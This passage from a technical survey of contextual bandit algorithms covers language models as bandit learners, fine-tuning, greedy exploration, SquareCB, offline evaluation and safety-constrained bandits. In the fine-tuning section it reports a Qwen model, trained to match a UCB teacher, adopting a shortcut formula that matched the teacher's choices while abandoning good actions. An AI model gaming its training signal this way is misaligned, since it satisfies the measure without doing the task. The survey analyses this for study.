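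BC-ICL is still slow. On Isolet, it took 4.0 seconds per round with TabPFN and 1.1 with TabICL, compared with about 0.6 for the neural baselines. Showing the network only the 2,000 past cases most similar to the current one reduced these times to 1.5 and 0.65 seconds, with comparable regret. These times are short enough for sending a few prompts a day, but not for choosing headlines on a busy news site.

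### Language models as bandit learners

A large language model can also act as a bandit learner if its prompt describes the problem and the results so far and asks for the next action. The model's parameters don't change, so any exploration must come from how it responds to the prompt. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* and found that models mostly failed to explore when given the raw history. GPT-4 did well when the prompt summarised how often each action had been tried and its average reward, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Such summaries are easy to write for a few actions, but not when every round has a different context.

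*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models on bandits without contexts. The models did better when told to find out which action had the highest success rate than when told to maximise total reward, which often led them to commit early to a poor action. With the better instruction, GPT-4 was competitive with standard algorithms when two success rates differed by 0.4 or more, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2.

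A model might fail at such a task because it doesn't explore, or because it can't work out from the data which action looks best. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested these abilities separately, with models up to GPT-5.2. To test whether models could read the data, they gave each one a history and asked which action was currently best. With five actions and no contexts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially when the history was long or the actions' average rewards were close, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Difficulty reading the data therefore partly explains the earlier failures to explore.

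Contexts made the task much harder. With two actions, two context features and linear rewards, GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none did better than ordinary linear regression. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 when it could run Python code, but the experiment then cost about $70 and took over six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code. With five actions and five features, GPT-4o did best when given a summary of similar past cases, choosing correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

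Another task was described in words, with contexts such as objects in a room and with nonlinear rewards. Linear regression was the wrong model for these rewards and found the best action only 70 per cent of the time, but it still outperformed every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o tested. A bandit that relied on the GPT models to predict rewards would have started with a worse predictor than LinUCB's.

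The models were much more useful for proposing actions. In one test, the actions were 1,682 films, more than UCB1 could try in 1,000 rounds. A language model picked a shortlist of ten, and UCB1 then learned which of them a given user liked. Average total reward was 672 with Qwen-2.5's shortlist, 735 with Mistral-7B's, and 570 with ten random films. In another test, GPT-4o proposed titles for scientific abstracts, and these were closer to the real titles than ones a search method picked from other papers. The model only used its general knowledge to narrow the options, and UCB1 still decided how often to try each one, though Harris and Slivkins call the model's role exploration.

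### Fine-tuning and greedy behaviour

Training a language model on bandit problems can help it learn better on average. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-action problems of 50 rounds and tested them for up to 300 rounds. The prompt always gave how many times each action had been tried and its average reward. Some models learned from worked examples of a UCB rule, and others learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded good outcomes or matching the UCB rule's choice.

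The table shows results for the larger model on problems with normally distributed rewards. The last column gives the share of 64 runs in which the learner never chose the best action from round 150 on.

| Learner | Average reward | Greedy choices | Best action abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0% |
| UCB rule (the teacher) | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
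| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for outcomes | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |

Training raised the average reward by about a third, but the model rewarded for matching UCB abandoned the best action in six runs, compared with three for its teacher and none for the untrained model. The difference between six and three could easily be chance. The model's written reasoning gives better evidence of a real change. In 98 per cent of its explanations, it used the formula

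$$\hat\mu_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}},$$

where a UCB rule has $\ln t$ in place of $\ln(n_a+1)$. The model's bonus depends only on the action's own number of tries, so it stops changing when the learner drops the action. With $C=0.5$, an action whose single try gave a reward of 0 keeps a score of 0.42 forever. The teacher's score for it would be 0.99 by round 50 and 1.19 by round 300.

The training signal encouraged this shortcut. A UCB rule chooses the action with the highest average more often as a run goes on, so a model that always picks that action matches its teacher most of the time. The teacher was also risky, because its constant of 0.5 is about a third of the value that suits rewards with a standard deviation of 1. It therefore explored as if the noise were much smaller. Over a run as short as 300 rounds, such overconfidence can raise the average reward.

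A model trained to imitate worked examples with rewards of 0 or 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when it was later given negative rewards, and then often didn't use its own calculations. Chen and colleagues tested only relatively small models, and the newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, so the results don't establish how later models explore.

### Weighting a language model's guesses

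A language model's knowledge could still help an ordinary bandit learner that has little data. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, had GPT-4o-mini guess the reward of every action that LinUCB didn't take. LinUCB then learned from each guess as if it were a fraction $w$ of a real observation:

$$V_a\leftarrow V_a+w\,xx^\top,\qquad b_a\leftarrow b_a+w\,\hat r\,x,$$

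where $\hat r$ is the guess and the estimated coefficients are $V_a^{-1}b_a$. To set $w$, the model also forecasts the reward of the chosen action before the outcome is known. The learner keeps a moving average $E$ of the squared errors of these forecasts and sets $w=0.3\,e^{-10E}$, so larger errors reduce the weight.

On a news dataset with five articles per round, the researchers ran each version once for 100 rounds:

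| Version | Regret |
|---|---|
| LinUCB alone | 32 |
| Guesses from a general prompt, constant weight 0.1 | 35 |
| Guesses from a prompt about this user's clicks, constant weight 0.1 | 26 |
| The same guesses, weighted by measured error | 33 |

The paper's headline reduction of 19 per cent comes from the constant weight, and weighting by measured error removed the gain. The gain amounts to about six clicks in a single run, which chance could produce. In the Mushroom dataset, the prompt contained coded descriptions and eating a poisonous mushroom carried a penalty of 35 units. There, the guesses raised regret from 265 to 295 with the general prompt, and to 365 when the prompt also included the features of past mushrooms.

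Pershin and colleagues conclude that their gate was too strict and suppressed useful guesses, but their figures don't quite fit this explanation. They report a moving average between 0.05 and 0.08. For those values, the formula gives weights between 0.13 and 0.18, which are higher than the constant weight that did better. Yet they also report that the weight fell below 0.02 by round 100.

Squared error is also a poor measure of calibration, because it includes noise. About 38 per cent of rounds contained an article the user had clicked, so a random choice among five would get a click 7.6 per cent of the time. A forecaster that always predicted 7.6 per cent would have an average squared error of 0.07 on random choices, about the same as the language model's. The model's small errors may therefore show only that clicks are rare, not that the model can predict which articles a user will like.

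The guesses also reduce LinUCB's uncertainty without adding real data. Suppose the only feature is a constant and the learner never tries some action in 100 rounds. At a weight of 0.1, the guesses count as ten observations, and the action's bonus falls to 30 per cent of its starting value. If the guesses are too low, LinUCB gives a good action a low estimate and a small bonus, an error that doesn't correct itself. The gate can't detect this error because it measures the model's errors only on the actions that LinUCB takes.

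## Exploring without uncertainty estimates

Every method so far has needed some measure of uncertainty about each action, and for neural networks these measures are computationally demanding, unreliable or both. The strongest argument against the thesis is that a learner can do without them. A simple formula can guide exploration well using reward predictions alone, and if contexts vary enough, even a greedy learner may gather all the data it needs.

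### From forecasts to probabilities

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, introduced SquareCB, which works with any regression method that can forecast rewards. Call the action with the highest forecast the leader. Each round has three steps:

1. The regression method forecasts the reward $\hat y_a$ of each of the $K$ actions in the current context.
2. Each action other than the leader gets probability
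$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,(\hat y_{\text{leader}}-\hat y_a)},$$
and the leader gets the rest.
3. The learner draws an action from these probabilities, and the regression method learns from the reward.

The formula, known as inverse-gap weighting, goes back to a 1999 paper by Abe and Long on linear rewards. With three actions, forecasts of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and $\gamma=20$, the second action has probability $1/(3+2)=0.20$, the third has $1/(3+8)\approx0.09$, and the first has the remaining 0.71 or so. A larger $\gamma$ means less exploration. At $\gamma=0$ all three actions are equally likely, and at $\gamma=200$ the first action has probability 0.94.

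If the forecasts are right, this exploration sacrifices little reward. Exploring the second action lowers expected reward by $0.1\times0.20=0.02$ units per round, and exploring the third lowers it by $0.4\times0.09\approx0.036$. No action can lower it by more than $1/\gamma$, here 0.05, because a larger gap brings a lower probability. Epsilon-greedy has no such limit, since it explores terrible actions as often as promising ones.

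If the forecasts are wrong, the learner finds out. Suppose the third action is really the best. Then the forecasts have misjudged the gap between it and the leader by more than 0.4. The learner still takes the third action in one round out of eleven, so its log will contain evidence of the error. Foster and Rakhlin make this precise with an inequality that holds in every round:

$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\Big[\big(\hat y_a-f^*(x,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

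A large loss therefore requires large forecast errors on actions the learner has a real chance of taking, and a good regression method can't go on making such errors. Let $E_T$ be a limit on the sum of the squared errors over $T$ rounds. With $\gamma=\sqrt{KT/(E_T+\ln(2/\delta))}$, the regret satisfies

$$R(T)\le4\sqrt{KT\,E_T}+8\sqrt{KT\ln(2/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The theorem assumes that the regression method's family of reward functions contains the true one. It also assumes that the limit $E_T$ holds on data the learner chose, which is a stronger requirement than accuracy on a fixed dataset. The theorem allows contexts to arrive in any order, even one an opponent picks.

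For linear rewards with $d$ features, a known forecasting method achieves $E_T\le d\ln(T/d)$. With two actions, six features and $\delta=0.05$, SquareCB's regret bound is then about 5,900 units over 10,000 rounds, half the earlier figure for OFUL. But SquareCB's bound grows with the number of actions, and with eight actions the two bounds are about equal.

SquareCB's advantage is clearer for complicated reward models. With a finite list of candidate reward functions, $E_T$ grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Foster and Rakhlin note that the regret of optimism and Thompson sampling can grow in proportion to the length without strong assumptions about the candidates.

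An extreme case shows how this can happen to an optimistic learner. A million people each open the health app once, and silence has a mean reward of 0.9 for all of them. Under one candidate reward function, which is the true one, prompts never work. Under each of a million others, prompts always work for one particular person and never for anyone else. For each new person, the optimistic learner can't rule out a reward of 1, so it sends a prompt, loses 0.9, and learns nothing about the next person. It loses 900,000 units in total, even though all its confidence limits are valid. With a regression method that averages the candidates, SquareCB predicts almost no reward from a prompt and loses only a few thousand units. Thompson sampling with equal prior weight on every candidate would lose about one unit, so this failure comes from optimism, not from estimating uncertainty.

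### One number for all the uncertainty

SquareCB does rely on one uncertainty estimate. The formula for $\gamma$ contains $E_T$, which describes how wrong the regression may be over the whole run. If the forecasts are less reliable, $\gamma$ has to be smaller, and the learner explores more in every context. $\gamma$ also has to be smaller when the model has the wrong shape. If even the best function in the family can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, Foster and Rakhlin use a different formula, under which $\gamma$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2K}/\epsilon$. With three actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, that limit is about 24, however long the run.

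Someone has to supply this number, and it can be wrong like any other uncertainty estimate. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) points out that the error limit required by FALCON, a relative of SquareCB, is hard to establish in practice, and that a badly chosen limit makes the algorithm either purely greedy or uniformly random.

Pooling the uncertainty also has a drawback when the learner knows some contexts much better than others. Suppose the app has thousands of daytime records and only about a dozen from night-shift workers, and the forecasts for three messages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in both cases. SquareCB uses the same probabilities, 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09, for both groups.

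- By day, with standard errors of 0.01, the ranking is no longer in doubt. Thompson sampling would practically always send the best message, while SquareCB gives up 0.056 units per round, or about 560 over 10,000 rounds.
- At night, with standard errors of 0.25, Thompson sampling would send the three messages about 58, 36 and 6 per cent of the time. SquareCB tests the second message, the only close rival, little more than half as often.

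This follows from how the guarantee works. The inequality above holds in each round for any reward function, so the rule protects even against reward functions that the data ruled out long ago. It also treats a well-tested action and an untested one the same if their forecasts are equal. In the earlier problem with 99 fair coins and one unknown action, SquareCB therefore takes as long to try the unknown action as a learner that breaks ties at random.

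The waste adds up over long runs. The example with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4 can be treated as a linear problem with two features. If the forecasts are accurate, SquareCB with the theorem's $\gamma$ loses about 200 units over 10,000 rounds, close to UCB1's 184. Over a million rounds, it loses about 3,600, compared with 276 for UCB1.

Later theory has extended the approach without removing this limitation. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) gives a general framework that includes FALCON and handles very large action sets. It refits the model only about $\log T$ times, and its regret bound holds for every context at once. But within each stretch of rounds, it still uses one value of $\gamma$ for all contexts, regardless of how often the learner has seen each one.

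SquareCB therefore weakens the thesis without refuting it. A learner with a flexible model and no reliable uncertainty estimates for individual actions may well do better using one cautious value for all actions than many bad estimates. But SquareCB would discard useful information if the estimates were good and the data uneven.

### When contexts explore on the learner's behalf

A more radical objection is that deliberate exploration may be unnecessary. The greedy learner in the opening example got stuck because it faced the same choice every round. If contexts vary, an action that looks bad in one context may look good in another, so the learner keeps collecting data about it.

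Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove a version of this for linear rewards in which each action has its own coefficients. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb E\big[xx^\top\mathbf 1\{x^\top u\ge0\}\big]\Big)\ \ge\ \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. With two actions, the current estimates split the possible contexts in half with a flat boundary, and the greedy learner takes one action on each side. The condition guarantees that wherever the boundary falls, each side contains contexts that vary in every direction. Both actions then keep receiving informative data, and both sets of coefficients converge to the truth.

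In the simplest case there is one feature $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and action $i$ has mean reward $\beta_ix$. The greedy learner takes the action with the larger estimated slope when $x$ is positive and the action with the smaller one when $x$ is negative, so each action gets half the rounds, however bad the estimates are.

Under this condition the greedy learner's regret grows like $\log T$, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The proof also requires contexts where the two actions have nearly equal expected rewards to be reasonably rare. Its bound is proportional to $1/\lambda_0^2$, so weak diversity makes the bound much larger.

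The condition fails if the features include a constant, as they do in most regressions, because some vectors $u$ then put every context on the same side. In effect, it requires each action to be better in a fair share of contexts. A new prompt that is slightly better than the old one for every user at every time of day would violate it.

The greedy learner can also fail when there are more than two actions. If it estimates their slopes at 1, 0.5 and −1, it takes the first action when $x$ is positive and the third when $x$ is negative. It never takes the second, even if that action's true slope is 2. For such cases, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy play succeeds with some probability.

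"Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits" proposes Greedy-First, which starts with a greedy algorithm, checks whether every action is receiving sufficiently varied data, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if not. In the paper's simulations, it outperformed methods that always explore. But the check is itself a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on how much data the learner has about each action in each direction of feature space, which the matrix $V$ in LinUCB also records.

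Another line of work assumes only a little random jitter in the contexts. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, study linear rewards with one set of coefficients for all actions, and add normally distributed noise to each action's features. They prove that a greedy learner that updates in batches nearly matches the Bayesian regret of any other algorithm on the same problem, up to logarithmic factors. The jitter makes the greedy learner's data rich enough to simulate a run of the other algorithm, slowed down by some factor. At round $t$, the greedy learner therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm had after some constant fraction of $t$ rounds.

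When all actions share the same coefficients, any action's reward gives information about them. A greedy algorithm can therefore work even if one action is best in every round, a case that covariate diversity rules out. The guarantee depends on random variation in the contexts and weakens as that variation shrinks. The variation must also affect rewards, so adding random numbers to the recorded contexts wouldn't help.

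*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, which introduced the decoys of the opening section, shows the limits of these positive results. For any finite set of candidate reward functions, greedy play has sublinear regret from every starting dataset if and only if the problem is "self-identifiable", meaning that learning the true rewards of an inferior policy is always enough to show that it is inferior. Suppose that, in every candidate reward function for the app, the success rates of A and B added up to 1.1. Playing A would reveal that A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and therefore that B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so the greedy learner would switch to B.

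Any reasonable algorithm succeeds on such problems, so the greedy learner deserves little credit for it. The paper works through several standard families:

| Reward structure | Greedy play |
|---|---|
| Linear, without contexts | Fails on almost all problems |
| Linear, with contexts | Succeeds if contexts are diverse enough, may fail if they vary in few directions |
| Smooth but otherwise arbitrary, with or without contexts | Fails on almost all problems |

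The last row matters most for modern systems. A linear model applies what it has learned about an action in one region of contexts to all the others, but a flexible model applies it only to similar contexts. If an action looks bad for night-shift workers, a system with a flexible model stops trying it on them, and data from daytime users does little to correct the estimate, however varied those users are.

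"Fails" means linear regret, but the loss per round may be tiny. The paper's general lower bound on the probability of getting stuck is of order $e^{-cK/\Gamma^2}$, where $K$ is the number of actions, $\Gamma$ measures how far apart the candidate functions are, and $c$ is a constant. With $K=2$, $\Gamma=0.1$ and $c=1$, the bound is about one in $10^{87}$. The true probability can be much higher (it was two in three in the opening example), but a designer can't tell from the theorem alone whether to worry.

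### The bake-off of 2018

Experiments brought the greedy rule its most favorable attention. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared practical algorithms on more than 500 public datasets, nearly all for classification. Each class became an action, as in the neural-network benchmarks described earlier. All the algorithms used linear models and updated them after every example.

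RegCB was the optimistic method in the comparison. It takes all the regression models that fit past data almost as well as the best one, and uses the range of their predictions as a confidence interval. Cover-NU trains several policies to differ from one another and randomises among them. Bagging is a bootstrapped version of Thompson sampling. The table covers 330 datasets that the researchers had not used to choose the algorithms' settings. Each entry is the number of datasets on which the row's method was significantly better than the column's, minus the number on which it was significantly worse.

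| | RegCB | Greedy | Cover-NU | Bagging | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | – | +7 | +26 | +49 | +68 |
| Greedy | −7 | – | +10 | +50 | +54 |
| Cover-NU | −26 | −10 | – | +22 | +57 |
| Bagging | −49 | −50 | −22 | – | +17 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −68 | −54 | −57 | −17 | – |

RegCB, an optimistic method, came first, closely followed by greedy, which never explores on purpose. Greedy's strong showing counts against the view that exploration is essential, but the ranking changes with how costs are coded and how the methods are tuned. RegCB led greedy by 7 datasets when a right answer had a cost of −1 and a wrong one had a cost of 0. With costs of 0 and 1 instead, that lead grew to 64, and greedy fell behind Cover-NU. With every method tuned separately on each dataset, Cover-NU came first and beat greedy by a margin of 93, although it also had the most settings to tune.

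Classification data also suit a greedy learner. Every class is the right answer for some examples, so each action is best in some contexts, much as covariate diversity requires. Of the 525 multiclass datasets, 404 had only two classes. An app would face a very different problem if it were choosing among several prompts that all worked fairly well, with one slightly better for nearly everyone.

The ranking also depended on dataset size. Greedy's margin over Cover-NU was 10 across all 330 held-out datasets and 23 on the 119 with at least 1,000 examples, so greedy was behind on the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that greedy and RegCB can have trouble finding good policies with few examples, while Cover-NU explores more efficiently from the start.

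Bietti and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their data didn't change over time, whereas real users' preferences do, and their scores ignored how useful a log would be for evaluating other policies. The study is also old by now, and it did not test how a greedy rule compares when the forecasts come from large neural networks.

### Randomness from fitting the model

A greedy learner can still behave randomly if its forecasts are random. Li and colleagues, who objected to FALCON, found such randomness in an ordinary way of training boosted trees, a popular model for business data. The model adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. To avoid fitting noise, practitioners set aside a random part of the data and stop adding trees when new ones no longer improve the forecasts there.

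Li and colleagues analyse a case with two actions and no contexts. The first tree forecasts the same reward for both actions, and the second adds the difference between their rewards. The learner trains on half the data and validates on the other half, and it keeps the second tree only if the same action does better in both halves. Otherwise the forecasts tie and the learner picks an action at random.

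Suppose two actions have each been tried 100 times, with observed success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.07. When the data are split randomly in half, the two halves favour different actions in about 15 per cent of splits. The learner then takes the worse-looking action half the time, or in about 8 per cent of all rounds. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior would also take it in about 8 per cent of rounds. In large samples, the chance of taking the worse-looking action equals the one-sided p-value of a test for a difference between the success rates.

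The learner computes no uncertainty estimate, but the randomness of its choices roughly matches how uncertain the ranking is given the data. This is closer to bootstrapping than to exploration without uncertainty, and it fits the thesis fairly well.

The result assumes that both actions have been tried many times, so it doesn't cover the case where greedy learners go wrong, which is when they drop an action after one or two failures. The simulations avoided that case by starting with 1,000 rounds of uniformly random choices. The simulations used about 200,000 decisions from an email campaign that offered customers incentives to extend their contracts. The researchers fitted a boosted-tree model to these records and treated it as the truth, so learners that used boosted trees had the right kind of model from the start.

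With only two context features, greedy play did much better with early stopping than with a fixed number of training steps, but tuned versions of FALCON and a similar exponential rule did better still. With all 113 context features and stable rewards, every method did about equally well, including plain greedy play. When customers' preferences shifted about a third of the way through, models with early stopping adapted faster, and adding explicit exploration gained little or nothing. The simulations suggest that a business with rich customer data and a random starting phase needs less deliberate exploration than textbooks recommend, but the theory covers only two actions, and two of the researchers work at Braze, a marketing-software company.

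### Why epsilon-greedy survives

Epsilon-greedy came last in the bake-off, and its regret guarantee is of order $T^{2/3}$, which is worse than SquareCB's $\sqrt T$. The main reasons to use it anyway are practical. It adds only a few lines of code to a system that already forecasts rewards, works with any model, and has one setting that a manager can understand. This simplicity helps because large-scale exploration tends to require substantial engineering support and management approval, as Raghavan and colleagues note. In 2020, Foster and Rakhlin knew of no large real-world deployment of a general-purpose algorithm with provably optimal regret.

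Epsilon-greedy also produces useful logs. The system knows the probability $p_t$ of every action it took, so a firm can estimate how a new policy $\pi$ would have done without running it:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}}{p_t}\,r_t.$$

This is inverse propensity scoring, a version of the earlier replay method that gives more weight to rounds with unlikely actions. Suppose the app has two actions and normally stays silent. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it sends a prompt in 5 per cent of rounds, or about 500 times in 10,000 rounds, and each prompt counts 20 times. If half of the prompts succeed, the app can estimate the value of always prompting with a standard error of about 0.03.

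Bietti and colleagues tested this by using each algorithm's log to estimate the value of choosing actions uniformly at random, whose true value they knew. Epsilon-greedy's logs gave good estimates, but the logs from Greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor ones because they concentrated on a few promising actions.

SquareCB is a compromise, since it also randomises with known probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1, no action's probability falls below $1/(K+\gamma)$, which is about 4 per cent for three actions and $\gamma=20$. At $\gamma=200$ this minimum drops to about 0.5 per cent, while epsilon-greedy's stays at $\varepsilon/K$ however long the system runs. In the opening example, epsilon-greedy's random choices lose 50 units over 10,000 rounds. A firm that expects to compare many future policies on the same log may reasonably accept that loss.

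## Limits on harm while the system is still learning

A firm that can accept losing 50 units of reward to exploration may still care who bears the loss, and when. Regret measures neither, because it adds up expected losses over all rounds and people. An app that loses 0.01 units in each of 10,000 rounds has a regret of 100. An app that makes the worst possible choice in each of its first 100 rounds, losing 1 unit each time, and then chooses perfectly has the same regret, but its first users bear the whole loss.

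A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ permits heavy losses early in learning. Ignoring constants, it allows a loss of 1,000 units over a million rounds, and all of that loss can occur in the first 1,000 rounds. UCB1, for example, may begin by sending a useless prompt 27 times in a row. Expected regret is also an average over runs, so it can be low even if a few rare runs have very large losses.

Severe harms are even easier to miss. If the reward is 1 whenever the user walks, a walk on which the user falls still counts as a success. The designers could subtract 100 units for a fall, but if a prompt causes one fall per 10,000 times it is sent, this would lower its average reward by only 0.01 units. The learner would still choose the prompt over sending nothing if it made users two percentage points more likely to walk.

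Designers who want more than low regret have to say what must not happen. Three common requirements differ in how much they rule out:

| Requirement | Example for the health app | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward stays near a baseline's | Users take at least 90 per cent of the walks that the old system would have produced | A few users bear all the losses |
| Every action meets a limit | The expected strain of each suggested walk is below a medical limit | An occasional severe outcome |
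| Some harms never occur | No user collapses on a walk that the app suggested | Little or no exploration where the risk is unknown |

### Staying close to a baseline

A company that wants to try a learning system usually has a baseline policy already in use. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, consider a manager who will let the learner run only if it never costs more than a share $\alpha$ of the baseline's reward. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the multiplier in LinUCB.) If $b_i$ is the baseline's mean reward in round $i$, the learner must satisfy, at every time $t$,

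$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}f^*(x_i,a_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}b_i .$$

Their algorithm, conservative linear UCB or CLUCB, adds one check to the usual optimistic rule:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It computes the lowest total reward, over all rounds so far and this one, that is still plausible if it takes that action.
3. It takes the action if this total is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. Otherwise it does what the baseline would have done.

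For each round in which CLUCB followed the baseline, it adds the baseline's mean reward, which the company knows from its records, to the total. For the rounds in which it explored, it adds the lowest combined reward that any single coefficient vector in its confidence ellipsoid would give. Because one vector has to account for all of these rounds, the resulting lower bound is higher than the sum of the rounds' separate worst cases, which leaves more room to explore.

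Suppose the baseline's mean reward is 0.5 and $\alpha=0.1$. At the start, the learner has no data on the new actions, so each exploration might earn nothing. After $n$ baseline rounds and $m$ explorations, the guaranteed total is $0.5n$ and the required total is $0.45(n+m)$, so the learner can explore as long as $m\le n/9$. After 100 baseline rounds, it can explore 11 times, because the guaranteed total of 50 covers the required 49.95. A twelfth exploration would raise the required total to 50.4, which is more than the guaranteed 50.

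Each baseline round adds 0.05 units to the budget, and each exploration uses 0.45 minus the reward it is sure to earn. Once the data show that a new prompt earns at least 0.3, trying it uses only 0.15, so the learner needs three baseline rounds for each try instead of nine. If this lower limit reaches 0.45, the learner can send the prompt any number of times.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB's regret is at most that of ordinary linear UCB plus a term for its caution that doesn't grow with the horizon $T$. The term stays constant because the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the optimistic learner's shortfall grows only like the square root of that number. If the shortfall were $2\sqrt t$ units after $t$ rounds, a budget growing by 0.05 per round would overtake it after 1,600 rounds. With $\alpha=0.05$, the budget would grow half as fast, by 0.025 per round,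 and would need 6,400 rounds. The constant is therefore larger for small $\alpha$. It is smaller if the baseline is nearly optimal, because following a good baseline adds little regret.

In simulations with 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB followed the baseline at first and then approached the regret of ordinary linear UCB. Kazerouni and colleagues report that it satisfied the constraint in all of the first 1,000 rounds, for every value of $\alpha$ they tried. Ordinary linear UCB violated it in many of those rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small. The simulated rewards were linear, as CLUCB assumes, so the simulations don't test what happens when rewards aren't linear.

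The guarantee holds only while the confidence set contains the true coefficients. Suppose a miscalibrated learner sets the lower limit on a new prompt's average reward at 0.45 when the true average is 0.2. Sending the prompt every time would then appear to satisfy the constraint, but the learner's total would fall towards 40 per cent of the baseline's. With the right model, data on the prompt would soon correct the error. With a model of the wrong shape they might not, but the company could still detect the failure from the total. The constraint requires an expected total of 4,500 units over 10,000 rounds, and chance typically moves a total of 0s and 1s by no more than about 50, so an actual total of 4,200 would show that something was wrong. If the confidence limits are too wide instead, the learner only stays on the baseline for longer.

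An error in the recorded baseline reward is harder to notice. If the baseline earns 0.6 per round but the records say 0.5, a learner that earns 0.45 in every round appears to meet the constraint while delivering only 75 per cent of what users would have received under the baseline. Kazerouni and colleagues also give a version for an unknown baseline, which uses a lower limit for the rewards the learner collected and an upper limit for the baseline rewards it gave up. Its regret grows at the same rate as when the baseline is known.

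### A baseline constraint for neural networks

Confidence ellipsoids are hard to extend to neural networks. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, replace them with SquareCB's exploration rule and a limit on the network's total forecast error. They state the problem in costs instead of rewards, so the learner's total cost must stay below $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's. In each round, their algorithm draws an action by inverse-gap weighting and adds up the network's forecast costs for the exploratory rounds and the known costs of the baseline rounds. It then adds an allowance for forecast error,

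$$16\sqrt{m\,\big(E_m+\ln(4/\delta)\big)},$$

where $m$ is the number of explorations so far and $E_m$ limits the regression method's excess squared error on them. It takes the action only if the sum is within the permitted cost.

For networks, the regret grows like $\sqrt{KT\ln T}+K\ln T/\alpha$ with $K$ actions. The regret from following the baseline now grows with the horizon $T$, but only logarithmically.

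The constants in the proof are very conservative. The theorem requires $E_m\ge1$, so with $\delta=0.05$ the allowance is at least $37\sqrt m$. With a baseline cost of 0.5, $\alpha=0.1$, and forecasts that predict the same cost for the new actions as for the baseline, the learner would need more than 7,000 baseline rounds to offset 100 explorations. If it instead assumed that every exploration had the highest possible cost of 1, it would need 900. Using the allowance requires fewer baseline rounds than this assumption only after about 5,500 explorations.

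Deb and colleagues tested two versions on six classification datasets over 5,000 rounds. Both had lower regret than a conservative version of LinUCB and kept to the constraint, which the ordinary versions of the same algorithms often broke. But the baseline policy always chose the same class, which is an easy standard to meet. With ten equally common classes, that policy would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

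The guarantee depends on the error limit $E_m$ and on the assumption that the family of cost functions contains the true one. It doesn't depend on calibrated intervals for individual actions, which the method doesn't use. If $E_m$ is too small, the allowance is too small, and the learner can exceed the cost limit without its own check detecting it.

### A limit on every action

A constraint on total reward lets a learner accumulate an allowance for harm. With a mean reward of 0.5 and $\alpha=0.1$, 10,000 baseline rounds create an allowance of 500 units of lost reward. The learner could then explore 1,111 times and earn nothing, and all of those rounds could involve night-shift workers.

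Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, require every single action to be safe. In their model the harm of an action with features $x$ is $\theta^{*\top}Bx$, and it must not exceed a limit $c$. The learner knows $c$ and the matrix $B$ but not the coefficients $\theta^*$, which also determine the reward. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, uses the same confidence set $\mathcal C_t$ in two opposite ways. Stated for rewards, it is

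$$\mathcal S_t=\{x:\ \theta^\top Bx\le c\ \text{ for every }\theta\in\mathcal C_t\},\qquad x_t=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal S_t}\ \max_{\theta\in\mathcal C_t}\ \theta^\top x .$$

An action is available only if it would be safe under the worst plausible coefficients. Among the available actions, the learner picks the one with the highest reward under the best plausible coefficients.

Suppose a rehabilitation app chooses the length $x$ of a patient's walk in hours. The benefit and the physical strain of the walk both equal $sx$, where $s$ is the patient's unknown sensitivity, and the strain must not exceed 1. Doctors know that $s$ is at most 2, so any walk of up to half an hour is known to be safe from the start. The patient's true sensitivity is 0.8, so the best safe walk lasts 1.25 hours and has a benefit of 1.

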